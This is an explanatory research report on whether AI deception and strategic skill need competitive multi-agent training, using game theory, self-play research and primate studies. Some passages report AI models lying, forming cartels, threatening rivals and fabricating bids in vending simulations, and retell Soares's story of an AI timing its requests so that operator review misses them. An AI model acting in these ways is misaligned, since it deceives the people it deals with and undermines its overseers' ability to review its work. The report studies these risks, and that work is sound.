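# Do Strategic and Deceptive Capabilities Require Training in Competitive Social Environments?

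## What the question asks

Deceiving opponents, manipulating colleagues, building alliances and winning fights are social skills, useful mostly where interests conflict. Humans have all of these skills and descend from a long line of ancestors who competed with one another. AI safety researchers want to know how closely these two facts are connected. If AI systems can acquire such skills only by competing with other agents, developers can avoid much of the danger by avoiding that kind of training. But if any sufficiently capable system has them, developers cannot prevent them by choosing a different training environment.

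In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that strategic and deceptive capabilities are closely connected to training in competitive social environments. He listed multi-agent training, in which several learning systems share an environment and affect one another's success, among the most dangerous ways to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Humans have skills and motivations, such as deception, manipulation and a hunger for power, that would be dangerous in an AGI, and competition with other humans plausibly drove the development of many of them. An AGI trained to answer questions or do other limited tasks would then plausibly be safer and less inclined to pursue its own goals. Ngo also thought multi-agent training was one of the most likely routes to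 AGI, because competing systems that keep improving give one another challenges of about the right difficulty.

He wrote at the start that he did not believe all eight claims as stated, though the one he singled out was about whether many well-behaved AIs could cause a catastrophe by interacting after release, not about training. He called the view on training only "plausible", and the evidence for it is a single case, human evolution. Rivalry, cooperation, language and the sharing of ideas all developed together in that case, so it cannot show which of them was responsible.

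One commenter on Ngo's argument pointed out that honesty also arose among competing humans, and was therefore unsure whether a system whose human observers reward its answers would turn out more deceptive or less. Another replied that honesty evolved because groups could enforce commitments and punish lies, and that no such pressure acts on a single system learning against a more or less static background of humans. This commenter thought deception would almost certainly beat honesty when an AI deals with people. The thread also discussed the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's arithmetic of altruism. Suppose a rare gene makes its carrier rescue drowning children at a one-in-ten risk of death. The carrier's own child has an even chance of sharing the gene, so rescues save five copies for each one lost. For a first cousin, the advantage nearly vanishes. Nobody in the thread settled whether AIs that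 evolved honesty towards each other would extend it to humans, who are not their kin. But the exchange weakens the simple version of Ngo's argument, because whether rivalry rewards lying or honesty depends on whether lies are punished. Knowing that a system was trained among rivals is therefore not enough to predict which it learned.

Ngo had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. In self-play, the system's opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself, so the opponent improves as the system does. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned partly this way. In an earlier essay, *Multi-agent safety* (2020), Ngo imagined a much richer setting, in which agents in a simulated world earn reward only for gathering virtual food. While competing for food, they might work out theories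 of the simulated physics, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions, even though none of this is rewarded directly. Deception could also develop without being rewarded directly.

### The skills

Strategic deception is causing a false belief in another agent because the false belief serves a goal. A language model that invents a book title misleads its reader, but if the invention serves no goal, it is an error rather than strategic deception. There is more disagreement about how much of a mind the deceiver must have. Cognitive scientists link deception to theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent knows, believes or wants. A person with theory of mind can predict that a friend will look for her keys in the drawer where she left them, even though someone has moved them. The same ability lets a liar choose a lie that the listener is likely to believe.

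In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues (2023) don't require a system to have literal beliefs or goals for its behaviour to count as deceptive. They look for regular patterns of behaviour that create false beliefs in users and result from optimising for something other than truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), likewise counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a false belief and then to an action that benefits the sender, whatever goes on inside the sender.

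Functional definitions like these suit machines, whose inner states are hard to read, but they can be too broad. They would count a harmless hoverfly that benefits from misleading birds with its wasp-like stripes, even though the fly has learned nothing. For a question about learning, a more useful test is whether the behaviour changes with the circumstances. If an agent stops misleading once the listener knows the truth, or once the false belief no longer benefits the agent, it was using that belief to achieve something. An experimenter can check this without access to the agent's inner states.

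Manipulation is influencing what someone believes or does by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. It does not require saying anything false. For example, a salesman who notices that a customer is lonely can keep her talking for an hour, without lying to her, until she signs a contract she would have refused at the start.

Coalition-building means getting others to work together toward a goal that none could reach alone, and keeping them together when someone offers one of them a better deal. Conflict skills include making threats, retaliating, and judging when to fight and when to settle. A group can have these abilities even if none of its members does. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson (2026) cites a warning from Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that agents in combination may develop dangerous capabilities that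 none of them has individually. Testing one system at a time can miss these capabilities entirely.

The four skills don't necessarily develop together. A good general may be a terrible liar, and if a program learned to bluff by playing against itself, we can conclude little about whether it could maintain an alliance.

### Being able and being inclined

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, while a disposition is what it tends to do unasked. Ngo's argument covers both, since he discusses skills and motivations together, but either can easily exist without the other. A three-year-old who denies touching the cake when he has chocolate around his mouth has the disposition to deceive but not the capability. An honest actor who can play a convincing swindler has only the capability.

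AI developers test separately for the ability to deceive and the tendency to do so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 covers misleading behaviour towards users separately from capabilities that would help the model evade safeguards, such as hiding a secret password. Opus 4.8 outperformed its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on nearly all of the company's general capability tests, yet Anthropic found substantially lower rates of misaligned behaviour in it, including deception. This is a fall in the tendency to deceive, and does not mean that the newer model would lie less skilfully on request.

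Training can apparently also increase the tendency to deceive. Anderson writes that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, the model lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a business simulation with competing AI agents. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which was trained without that component, probably because the model lost the inclination to lie rather than the ability. However, Anthropic also blamed business-specific training and dropped both together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, fabricated supplier bids and broke truces while setting a record on a vending simulation.

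A model that shows no deception in a test may be unable to deceive, or it may have the ability but not have used it. Evaluators try to rule out the second possibility through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to bring out a model's full ability.

### What counts as training

Ngo's main example of training is evolution. Rivalry over many generations selects for brains that are good at competing, even if no individual learns anything. *Multi-agent safety* compares this long period to the early, general stage of training an AI. It compares a human lifetime to the brief "fine-tuning" that follows, since people need only a few years to learn modern jobs that evolution never selected anyone for.

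An individual can learn strategy and deception by competing, as a card player learns to bluff by losing money to people who call. People can also learn by reading about competition they took no part in. Someone who has studied diplomats' letters and the transcripts of fraud trials has seen moves that other people worked out against live opponents.

Language models learn first from text. In pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust a network so that it better predicts what comes next in a very large body of mostly human text. Anthropic pretrained Opus 4.8 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then trained it further to be an assistant. Human text is full of lies, alliances and betrayals, and predicting what a con artist will say next requires some understanding of the con. Ngo touched on this difference when he compared humans with GPT-3, OpenAI's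 2020 language model. GPT-3's developers trained it directly to output language, whereas evolution selected humans only for genetic fitness, and language emerged because it improved that fitness.

In real learners these routes overlap. A child raised without rivals would still have a brain shaped by selection among rivals. A language model trained without opponents has still learned from the writing of millions of people who have faced them. In machine learning, selection and experience are also harder to separate, because much the same process of small adjustments builds a network's basic abilities and later teaches it particular tasks. An experiment that removes only one of these routes cannot show that a skill arose without rivalry.

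Training with human graders is a borderline case. Competitive social training is learning or selection in which success depends on outdoing other agents that adapt in turn, and a grader who marks answers against a fixed standard is not such an agent. Training can still reward deception, because a confident falsehood may score better than an honest "I don't know" if the grader cannot check the answer. Ngo (2022) argued in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* that realistic training processes plausibly lead to misaligned AGI, and rewarding a model for fooling a grader is one way this could happen without competing agents. But if the developers keep improving their graders to catch the latest tricks while the model keeps finding new ones, each side is adapting to the other, and the training has become competitive even if nobody planned it.

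### Required, sufficient, or just faster

If rivals are required, no learner acquires the skill without them, so one clean counterexample refutes the claim. The claim that rivals are sufficient means that any learner who trains among them acquires the skill. This is already false, because Go programs became superhuman through self-play without learning to lie, since both players see the whole board and neither has anything to tell the other. A claim that rivals speed learning up concerns quantities, such as how much data or computing a learner needs to reach a given level. Testing it takes measurements at several points in training, because two learners that differ greatly after a week may be level after a year.

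Ngo claimed that multi-agent training is more dangerous than other training methods, which doesn't depend on any of the strong readings of the question. It could be more dangerous because it produces deceptive skill sooner, or because it makes a system that could deceive anyway more inclined to do so. A language model that lies expertly without ever having faced a rival would show that competitive training isn't necessary for deceptive skill, but it wouldn't refute Ngo's comparison.

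### Four candidate answers

The candidates differ in what they predict for a generally capable learner in three situations.

| Answer | No rivals and no human records | After reading human text | After practice against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are necessary | Poor at deception, however good at other things | Can describe tricks but fails against live opponents | Large gain from a low base |
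| General capability is enough | Skilled in proportion to its general ability | Little further change | Little gain beyond what any hard practice gives |
| Human text supplies the experience second-hand | Poor at deception | Skilled, above all in situations people have written about | Small gain |
| General capability gives a base that practice with rivals sharpens | Some skill, growing with general ability | Somewhat more skill | Large gain on top of the base |

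The necessity view rests on the idea that some knowledge can be learned only by facing an opponent, such as how long a bluff will hold before the other side catches on and what to do when it has. People who think general capability is enough see deception as ordinary planning that takes other minds into account. They argue that a system that can predict what others will believe, and can search for actions that achieve its goal, will find lies among those actions even if no one has ever lied to it.

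The second-hand view is closer to the necessity view than it may appear, because it implies that somebody had to face rivals and that the learner inherits the results. Unlike the general-capability view, it predicts that removing accounts of deceit from the training text should reduce the skill, even if the learner stays as clever as before. The mixed view's distinctive prediction, in the last column, is that practice against rivals should add a good deal to the skill of a learner that already had some, and more than the same amount of solitary practice would.

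Under every view except strict necessity, a language model can deceive without ever having competed, so catching one in a lie rules out at most the strict necessity view. The situation in the first column would best distinguish between the remaining views, but it is the hardest to arrange because the most capable general learners built so far learned from human text.

### An ideal experiment

An ideal experiment would start with many copies of one untrained network and vary three things independently. The first is whether a copy trains among adapting rivals. The second is whether it trains on ordinary human text, a version of that text without deceit and strategy, or no text. The third is its level of general capability, which the experimenter would vary by changing the network's size and the computing used to train it. Copies at the same level would have the same network design, total computing,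 amount of practice and scale of rewards.

The copies trained without rivals need equally demanding tasks. Rivals give a learner opponents to outwit, but they also become harder to beat as it improves, and *Multi-agent safety* acknowledges that a complex environment could challenge a single agent in a similar way. So one comparison group should work alone on problems that get harder as it improves, and another should train with partners who share its goals. If the copies with rivals then deceive better than both groups, neither the difficulty of the problems nor the presence of other agents can explain the difference.

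Every copy should be tested on games and opponents that no group has met, and each player should have some private information so that there is something to lie about. Each copy would play once with instructions to deceive and the best available elicitation, to measure capability, and once with only a goal to pursue, to measure disposition. Extra training used for elicitation can teach the skill it is supposed to reveal, so every group should get the same small amount.

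Outsiders cannot answer this question by looking at what AI companies already do. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that public information about multi-agent training at the leading laboratories shows only the training of subagents, which are models that learn to work under the direction of an orchestrating model. This training is cooperative, though he expects more varied kinds to follow.

Even with unlimited money, an experiment on this question would face two problems. Rivalry may raise general capability, as Ngo expects, so comparing only equally capable copies of a model would remove part of the effect being studied. Reporting the results with and without that adjustment would help. Removing deceit from the training text is a worse problem, because it would also remove most novels, court records and political history, and with them much of the information about what other people want and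 believe.

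## What game theory and learning theory predict

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A mathematician can solve a small game using only the rules, the payoffs and the assumption that every player wants to do as well as possible. The solution shows what a capable learner could work out without rivals to train against or records of human behavior to study. If the solution includes deception, that much deception doesn't require past experience with opponents.

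*When to Hold Em* (2021), a mathematical treatment of poker, shows that it makes sense to bluff even against a computer that plays perfectly, and uses a few lines of algebra to work out how much. Bluffing can therefore be worthwhile without rattling the other player into mistakes, although many people think of it as a psychological tactic for doing so.

### A game with one bet

Anna and Ben have each put 50 chips into a pot. Anna looks at her cards and knows whether she has the best hand or nothing. Ben knows only that the two are equally likely. Anna can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or she can bet 100 chips. If she bets, Ben can fold and let her take the pot, or call by adding 100 of his own, in which case the better hand takes everything. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, solve this game for a pot and a bet of any size.

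Anna should bet with the best hand, because betting never wins her less than checking. If she never bluffs with a worthless hand, Ben can safely fold whenever she bets, and her good hands win only the pot. If she always bluffs, Ben can call every time, and half her bets lose. She does best by bluffing unpredictably some of the time, and Ben does best by calling some of the time.

A rational player mixes two actions only if both have the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would always take the better one. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, each player must therefore mix at frequencies that make the other player's two actions equally good.

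Let *c* be the chance that Ben calls. When Anna has nothing, checking wins her nothing. A bluff wins the pot of 100 if Ben folds and costs her 100 if he calls. Bluffing and checking pay the same when

100 × (1 − *c*) = 100 × *c*,

so *c* is 1/2, and Ben calls half the time.

Now let *q* be the share of Anna's bets that are bluffs. Folding wins Ben nothing. Calling wins him 200, the pot plus her bet, if she is bluffing, and costs him 100 if she has the best hand. Calling and folding pay the same when

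200 × *q* = 100 × (1 − *q*),

so *q* is 1/3. Anna bets all her good hands and bluffs with half of her worthless ones. Over 100 deals this comes to 50 honest bets, 25 bluffs and 25 checks.

These strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Anna gains an average of 25 chips per deal, after subtracting the 50 she put in. If she always bluffed or never bluffed, and Ben noticed, she would only break even. Her bluffs earn no more than checking would, but they make her good hands earn more because Ben now calls those hands half the time.

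How often players should bluff and call depends on the size of the bet relative to the pot and on the odds of having the best hand. Under the formula in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the opponent calls a half-pot bet two times in three, and a quarter of the bets are bluffs. If Anna had the best hand at least two thirds of the time, she should bet 100 on every hand and Ben should always fold.

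*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a message as deceptive if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. When Anna bets with nothing, Ben's estimate that she has the best hand rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If she had checked, he would have known she had nothing. Her bet is therefore deceptive, even though Ben knows that a third of her bets are bluffs and makes no mistake in his reasoning. She has a reason to bluff only because Ben can't see her cards. If he could, he would call.

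### Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved a game in which each player holds a card the other can't see. Each player puts in one chip and draws a card from a pack of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The first player bets one chip or passes. If the first player passes, the second can bet or pass. A player facing a bet can match it or give up the pot. If neither gives up the pot, the higher card wins.

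The second player has exactly one equilibrium strategy. With a 3, she always bets or calls. With a 2, she never bets after a pass, but calls a bet one time in three. With a 1, she never calls, but bluffs one time in three after a pass.

The first player has a range of equilibrium strategies. He can open with a bet on a 3 with any probability *g*, provided that he bluffs with a 1 with probability *g*/3. He always passes a 2 at first, and if the second player then bets, he calls with probability *g*/3 + 1/3. If *g* is zero, he never bluffs, but he hides every 3 by passing, which Kuhn called underbidding. If *g* is one, he bets every 3 and bluffs with a third of his 1s. Every equilibrium strategy for the first player therefore includes bluffing, underbidding, or both.

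With any of these strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per deal. When *g* is zero, for instance, his average results in the six possible deals are −1, −1, 2/3, −4/3, 4/3 and 1, which add up to −1/3, or an average of −1/18 per deal. Kuhn thought it plausible that the disadvantage came from having to act first.

He also solved the game for other stakes. If the bet is twice the initial stake, neither player bluffs, and the game is worth zero to both. The right amount of bluffing can therefore be calculated from the payoffs, without drawing on anyone's experience. This refutes the claim that all deceptive skill must come from facing rivals, although bluffing in a game with three cards is a very small part of what people mean by deception.

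### Whether an imagined rival counts

Competitive social training requires rivals that adapt, and Kuhn solved his game without any. He discarded moves that could never help, such as calling with a 1, and solved the small table of payoffs that remained. He had to consider at every step what the opponent would do, but the opponent in that table doesn't learn, so these calculations aren't a form of competitive social training.

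Some computer methods instead solve a game through a form of self-play, in which the players' strategies adjust to one another over many rounds. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this can produce the same answer as solving the payoff table directly, so a calculation can take the place of a rival. If we counted imagined rivals as social training too, the necessity claim would be true by definition, since nobody can plan to mislead a person without considering that person. The claim would then be useless for deciding which kinds of training to avoid.

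Kuhn had a brain that evolved among rivals, and he mentioned using "poker sense" to shorten the list of strategies. However, linear programming, a standard technique that businesses also use to plan deliveries, can solve the same table without poker sense. But it can't write the table, so somebody has to supply the possible moves, the payoffs and the opponent's aims. Outside games, a deceiver usually has to find these out.

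### Where the calculation stops

Real opponents often don't play the equilibrium strategy. Suppose Ben calls every bet. Anna's equilibrium strategy still earns her 25 chips per deal, because she bluffs just often enough that his decision doesn't affect her average. If she noticed his habit and stopped bluffing, she would earn 50. If he called only a quarter of her bets, she could earn 37.5 by bluffing with every worthless hand. An equilibrium strategy in a game like this protects her against the best possible opponent, but to earn more against a weaker one she needs evidence about how he plays.

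With three players, an equilibrium strategy may not provide this protection. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes a family of equilibria for a version of the game with four cards. In all of them, the second player loses an average of 1/48 of a chip per deal. But by bluffing more often with weak cards, he can transfer up to 1/96 of a chip per deal from the first player to the third without changing his own average result, so his payoffs don't determine whether he will. A player can also lose more when the players follow strategies from different equilibria in the family. In one such combination, the second player's average loss grows to 1/32 of a chip per deal.

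Coalitions make the problem worse. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla must divide 300 chips by majority vote, so any two can split the chips and leave the third with nothing. No division is stable. If Anna and Ben take 150 each, Carla can offer Ben 160 and keep 140 for herself. Anna can then offer Ben 170, or try to win over Carla. For a division to be stable, every pair would need to have at least 300 chips between them, so the totals for the three pairs would add up to at least 900. That sum counts each player twice, so the players would need at least 450 chips, and there are only 300.

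A simpler version removes the bargaining. Each player secretly names a partner, and any two who name each other get 150 chips each. The rules treat all three players alike, so they give Anna no reason to prefer Ben to Carla. If everyone chooses at random, each possible pair forms a quarter of the time, so Anna is in a pair half the time and averages 75 chips. But if she knows Ben will name her, she can name him and be sure of 150. She can't deduce Ben's choice from the rules, however well she reasons.

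She doesn't have to compete with Ben to learn it, though. She might have watched him play with other people, or heard that he always sides with his neighbours. Building a coalition requires knowing the particular people involved, and competing with them is only one way to get that knowledge. In the version with bargaining, she would also have to judge whether Ben would desert her for ten more chips.

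Language causes a similar difficulty, because payoffs alone can't determine how a listener will understand a sentence. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoffs. Sobel shows that swapping the words in any cheap-talk equilibrium produces another equilibrium. If "good" and "bad" exchange meanings for both speaker and listener, for example, nobody's payoff changes. There is also always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message. Someone who writes an inflated letter of recommendation therefore has to know how much its readers discount praise. Readers who discount it correctly won't be deceived by the letter's lies, but a reader who is new to the custom will believe them.

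### The argument from autocurricula

Game theory says what good players do, but not how a learner becomes one. The best-known argument that it takes other learners comes from Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. An autocurriculum is a series of challenges that grows harder by itself because the other learners are improving too. As an argument that deception requires rivals, it has five premises:

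1. A learner can become only as clever as its environment demands.
2. People can't design new environments fast enough to keep a learner improving indefinitely.
3. When learners share an environment, each one's progress gives the others new problems.
4. These problems build on one another instead of going round in circles.
5. The solutions include strategic deception, and no other kind of training leads to it.

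Leibo and colleagues were explaining innovation in general and did not argue for the last premise. They wrote only that interaction "sometimes" produces a curriculum of this kind.

They illustrate how an environment limits a learner by imagining Go played alone. The aim is to surround as much of the board as possible, so the player puts stones all along the edge and then has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones makes the game deep enough to have occupied millions of people for millennia.

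When the opponent changes strategy, the learner's old reply stops working, and she has to find a new one and work out how to carry it out move by move. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation" because she tries new things only as a result of doing whatever currently works best. Her new reply then creates a problem for the opponent.

OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* describes simulated robots that learned in this way, in contests such as sumo wrestling. At first, OpenAI also rewarded the wrestlers for basics such as standing and staying near the centre of the ring, but it gradually reduced this reward to zero, until only pushing the opponent out counted. Across the contests, the robots learned to tackle, duck and fake, although OpenAI had not designed the environments to teach these skills. A fake makes the opponent react to a move that isn't coming, so a reward for winning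 was apparently enough to produce a simple kind of deception. But OpenAI identified these skills by analysing the robots' play, and did not report testing whether the robots stopped faking against an opponent who couldn't be fooled.

A robot trained at sumo stayed upright in a simulated wind it had never encountered, while robots trained only to walk fell over. The robots' fighting skills transferred less well. Robots trained against one opponent learned to counter that opponent's habits and failed against new opponents, so OpenAI had to train each robot against a varied group that included earlier versions.

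Leibo and colleagues question whether the problems that competing learners pose for each other build on one another. In rock-paper-scissors, each player can keep switching to whatever beats the other's last choice, and neither learns anything new after the first round of switches. A program that forgets how to beat old strategies can get stuck in the same kind of loop. In games with few strategies, they expect learning to settle at an equilibrium, so two programs that had mastered Kuhn poker would learn nothing more by playing each other. In Go, by contrast, self-play kept producing new ideas. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several opening patterns that human experts use and later dropped some in favour of new variations.

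Leibo and colleagues say autocurricula may not generate enough variety. They point out that other animals have rivals too, and suggest that humans escaped the cycles because their culture preserves what earlier generations worked out. If so, rivalry alone wasn't enough even for humans.

The weakest premise is that only competitive social training leads to deception. Kuhn's solution is a counterexample for small games. OpenAI concedes that designers could create tasks requiring each of the robots' skills, though it would take effort and ingenuity. Self-play is therefore an easier way to produce the skills, but not the only one. The challenges can also come from a group's own members rather than from rivals. Leibo and colleagues describe another kind of autocurriculum in which a group has to stop its members from overusing a shared resource, then get someone to do the policing, and then police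 the police. Members have reasons to cheat and to detect cheating, even if the group as a whole is trying to cooperate.

The premise about environments is also weaker than the Go example suggests. Solitary Go is unusually dull, but a mathematician working alone will never run out of theorems to prove. A learner could therefore become very capable without rivals, though this doesn't settle whether it could also deceive.

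### Deception from harmless parts

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that a system with enough general skill will arrive at deception. He was responding to researchers who hoped to train AIs not to deceive. In his view, whether deceiving its operators would help an AI reach its goals is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to find this one too. He therefore thinks developers cannot remove deception as if it were a separate component.

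He illustrates this with a story about an AI that designs a new kind of bacterium and sends instructions to a laboratory run by humans. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that leads towards deception. The AI notices that longer instructions cause longer delays. The delays happen because the operators are reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't think about this, since thoughts about review lead towards deception. It infers from past delays that there is a small chance its next instructions will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

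The AI tries to find out what causes the delays, but its thoughts keep stalling. The part of it that monitors stalled work treats this like any other obstacle and restates the problem more abstractly, as a network in which some points represent the operators and some numbers represent how carefully each tends to check. The AI then searches the network with methods it has used for strategy games and for routing computer traffic. The solution it finds is to send a dozen or so smaller requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. The AI has planned a way around human review, although every step was a normal problem-solving technique that its developers would want to keep.

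Soares calls the story unlikely and too specific, and says he expects real systems to reason in stranger ways. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, asked him why an AI with blocked thoughts would turn to an abstract network rather than something more mundane, and Soares agreed that this needed more explanation. But his argument depends on general techniques being useful for deception and on developers being unable to remove them without crippling the AI, not on the AI using such a network.

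One of the two remedies he mentions is to make sure that deception really wouldn't help the AI. In Kuhn poker, for example, doubling the bet removes all bluffing from the solution without changing the players' abilities. Doing the same for every goal an AI might pursue would be much harder.

The story is not a clear case of strategic deception, because choosing a weekday when operators check less carefully avoids their attention without necessarily giving them a false belief. Sobel argues that deception requires a model of how the audience will interpret a message, and the AI's network includes how often people check but nothing about what they believe. A system that can time its requests well might still be unable to answer a suspicious operator who asks why it sent them in that order.

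If we take Soares's argument to show that general capability is enough for skilled deception, its weakest premise is that a capable system will also know enough about the people it deals with. His AI could not have filled in the numbers on its network without detailed records of past delays and of the questions operators asked each day, just as Anna can't work out from the rules alone whether Ben will name her as his partner. But the AI got this information through ordinary work, from people who were not competing with it.

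## Comparisons between animal species

Ngo's evidence that rivalry produces strategic and deceptive skill came only from humans. Biologists can compare hundreds of species that differ in group size, in how fiercely they compete and in how often observers have seen them deceive. If such skills require rivals, animals with demanding social lives should deceive best and solitary animals should deceive poorly.

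The idea that social life made primates intelligent goes back to the 1960s, when the primatologist Alison Jolly studied lemurs in the wild. Lemurs were much worse than monkeys at handling objects but had similar social skills, so she concluded that social skills had come first. In 1976, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that apes have more intelligence than they need for finding food, and that they need the rest for dealing with one another. Unlike food, a companion may change its plans in response to an ape's own. *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), edited by Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, collected this research and described primates forming alliances, deceiving one another and making peace after fights.

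In 1992, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar gave the idea a measurable form. He reported that primates living in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The neocortex is a part of the mammalian brain involved in learning, memory and processing information. Dunbar's version became known as the social brain hypothesis. It differs in emphasis from "Machiavellian intelligence", although many writers use the two names for the same thing. Machiavellian intelligence emphasizes outwitting companions, which is close to what this report calls competitive social training, whereas Dunbar stresses the mental work of holding a large group together, which could be hard even if nobody cheated.

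### Why twenty species may be one piece of evidence

Comparative studies test whether two species averages, such as brain size and group size, rise together. Researchers must first allow for body size, because larger animals tend to have larger brains. Among primates, body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size, according to *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019), so the competing theories try to explain only the small remainder.

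Comparisons between species also have to allow for shared ancestry. Suppose ten monkey species descend from one ancestor that had a large brain and lived in large groups, and ten lemur species descend from one that had a small brain and lived alone. If none of them has changed much since, a graph of all 20 will show larger brains in larger groups. But the two traits have diverged together only once, which could be a coincidence. The evidence would be much stronger if species throughout the family tree that live in larger groups than their closest relatives also had larger brains. Most recent studies therefore use the family tree to estimate how similar two species should be through descent alone, and treat close relatives as partly repeating the same evidence.

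In *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*, Dunbar argues that comparisons between primates don't need the correction for shared ancestry. He writes that ancestry has little influence on traits such as group size, and that the correction never changed the outcome in some 30 tests of group size against brain size.

### Counting deception

A large brain is useful for many things besides deception, so it helps to measure deception directly. Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, counted incidents of deception in 18 primate species, using a catalogue that Byrne and Whiten had compiled by asking primatologists what deception they had seen. An incident qualified if an animal used a normal behaviour in a situation where another animal was likely to misread it, to the first animal's advantage. For example, a young baboon avoided an adult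 male's attack by staring around as baboons do when they have spotted a predator.

Researchers watch some species far more than others, so raw totals of reported deception would partly reflect observation time. After adjusting for this, Byrne and Corp found that species with a larger neocortex deceived more often. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect. In the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), Byrne attributed this to a deceiver's need to learn quickly about many individuals, including who is related to whom and who has quarrelled. He took the result as support for the Machiavellian hypothesis.

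The finding about group size weakens that conclusion. If having more rivals made animals more deceptive, larger groups should show more deception. Group size could still matter indirectly, by favouring a larger neocortex over many generations. But the result fits at least as well with the view that general capability is enough, since the animals with the most neocortex deceived most, regardless of group size.

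McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, studied 24 species and got a different result. They added newer reports to the catalogue, corrected for shared ancestry, and measured research effort by the number of scientific papers on each species. They scored each species from 0 to 3 for cooperation, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young. Species with higher scores deceived more, and if there were no real link, one this strong would appear in about one in 200 samples. Neocortex size no longer predicted deception. The pattern was similar when they used only the original catalogue, so the newer reports don't explain the disagreement with Byrne and Corp.

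Their explanation is that cooperation gives cheats something to exploit. In their model, animals meet repeatedly, and each can give its partner a benefit at a smaller loss to itself. Cooperators try to help only other cooperators. Plain cheats never help, and cooperators usually recognise them. Deceivers never help either, but they accept a small loss to hide that they are cheating.

Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.5 and raises the partner's by 1.5, hiding one's cheating lowers a deceiver's payoff by 0.1 per round, and cooperators mistakenly help a known cheat a fifth of the time. In a population of cooperators, each cooperator gets 1 per round, and a cheat who doesn't hide it gets only 0.3. A deceiver who succeeds 80% of the time gets help in 84% of rounds and a payoff of 1.16, so deceivers will spread. If the deception works only half the time, a deceiver gets 0.8 and deceivers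 die out.

If deceivers spread until no cooperators are left, plain cheats do better than deceivers because they don't spend effort on hiding their cheating. But cooperators and deceivers can both survive if cooperators get better at spotting deceivers as deceivers become more common. In the simplest version, the chance that a trick works equals the share of cooperators in the population. With the numbers above, the population then settles at half cooperators and half deceivers.

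The deceivers' rivals are their own partners, who are adapting to catch them, so a group that depends on cooperation can still provide competitive social training. Leibo and colleagues made a related point about groups that police a shared resource.

The records behind both studies are mostly anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson call their comparison initial support rather than an authoritative test. Observers who expect apes to be devious may notice more deception in them. The young baboon may also have learned only that staring around stops attacks, without understanding what the male believed. Better evidence exists for a few species. When researchers put bananas on platforms for tufted capuchin monkeys, low-ranking animals gave nearly all the false predator alarms, then ate while the dominant ones fled. But nobody has run such experiments on enough species to replace the anecdotes.

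### Fruit or company

The broader research on brain size doesn't settle whether social life was responsible either. Alex DeCasien began studying the question as a doctoral student after finding two studies that contradicted each other. One reported that monogamous primates had the largest brains, while the other reported this of species in which several males and females mate with one another. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, she recalls that both claimed to agree with the social brain hypothesis. If the hypothesis can fit either result, it doesn't make a very definite prediction about mating systems.

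In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies. After correcting for body size and ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Adding group size and mating system did not improve the prediction of brain size. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often needs peeling, so finding and eating it may take more intelligence than eating leaves. Fruit also provides more energy to support a large brain.

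Robert Barton, who had a similar study under review with Lauren Powell and Karin Isler, said in the Scientific American article *Food for Thought* that he also saw little or no effect of social life in these large datasets. But when his team considered more variables, fruit-eating was not a reliable predictor either.

Wartel and colleagues investigated how much such results depend on researchers' choices. They tested every combination of six possible predictors of brain size in 40 primate species. The number of females in a group significantly predicted total brain size in only four of the 32 combinations that included it, while fruit did so in 26 of its 32. When they used neocortex size instead, the number of females was significant in all 32 and fruit in none. They also reran the 2017 comparison. With updated figures for diet and other predictors, the effect of fruit was no longer significant,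 and with a different set of brain measurements, the effect of group size became significant. They concluded that the evidence doesn't justify singling out any of these theories.

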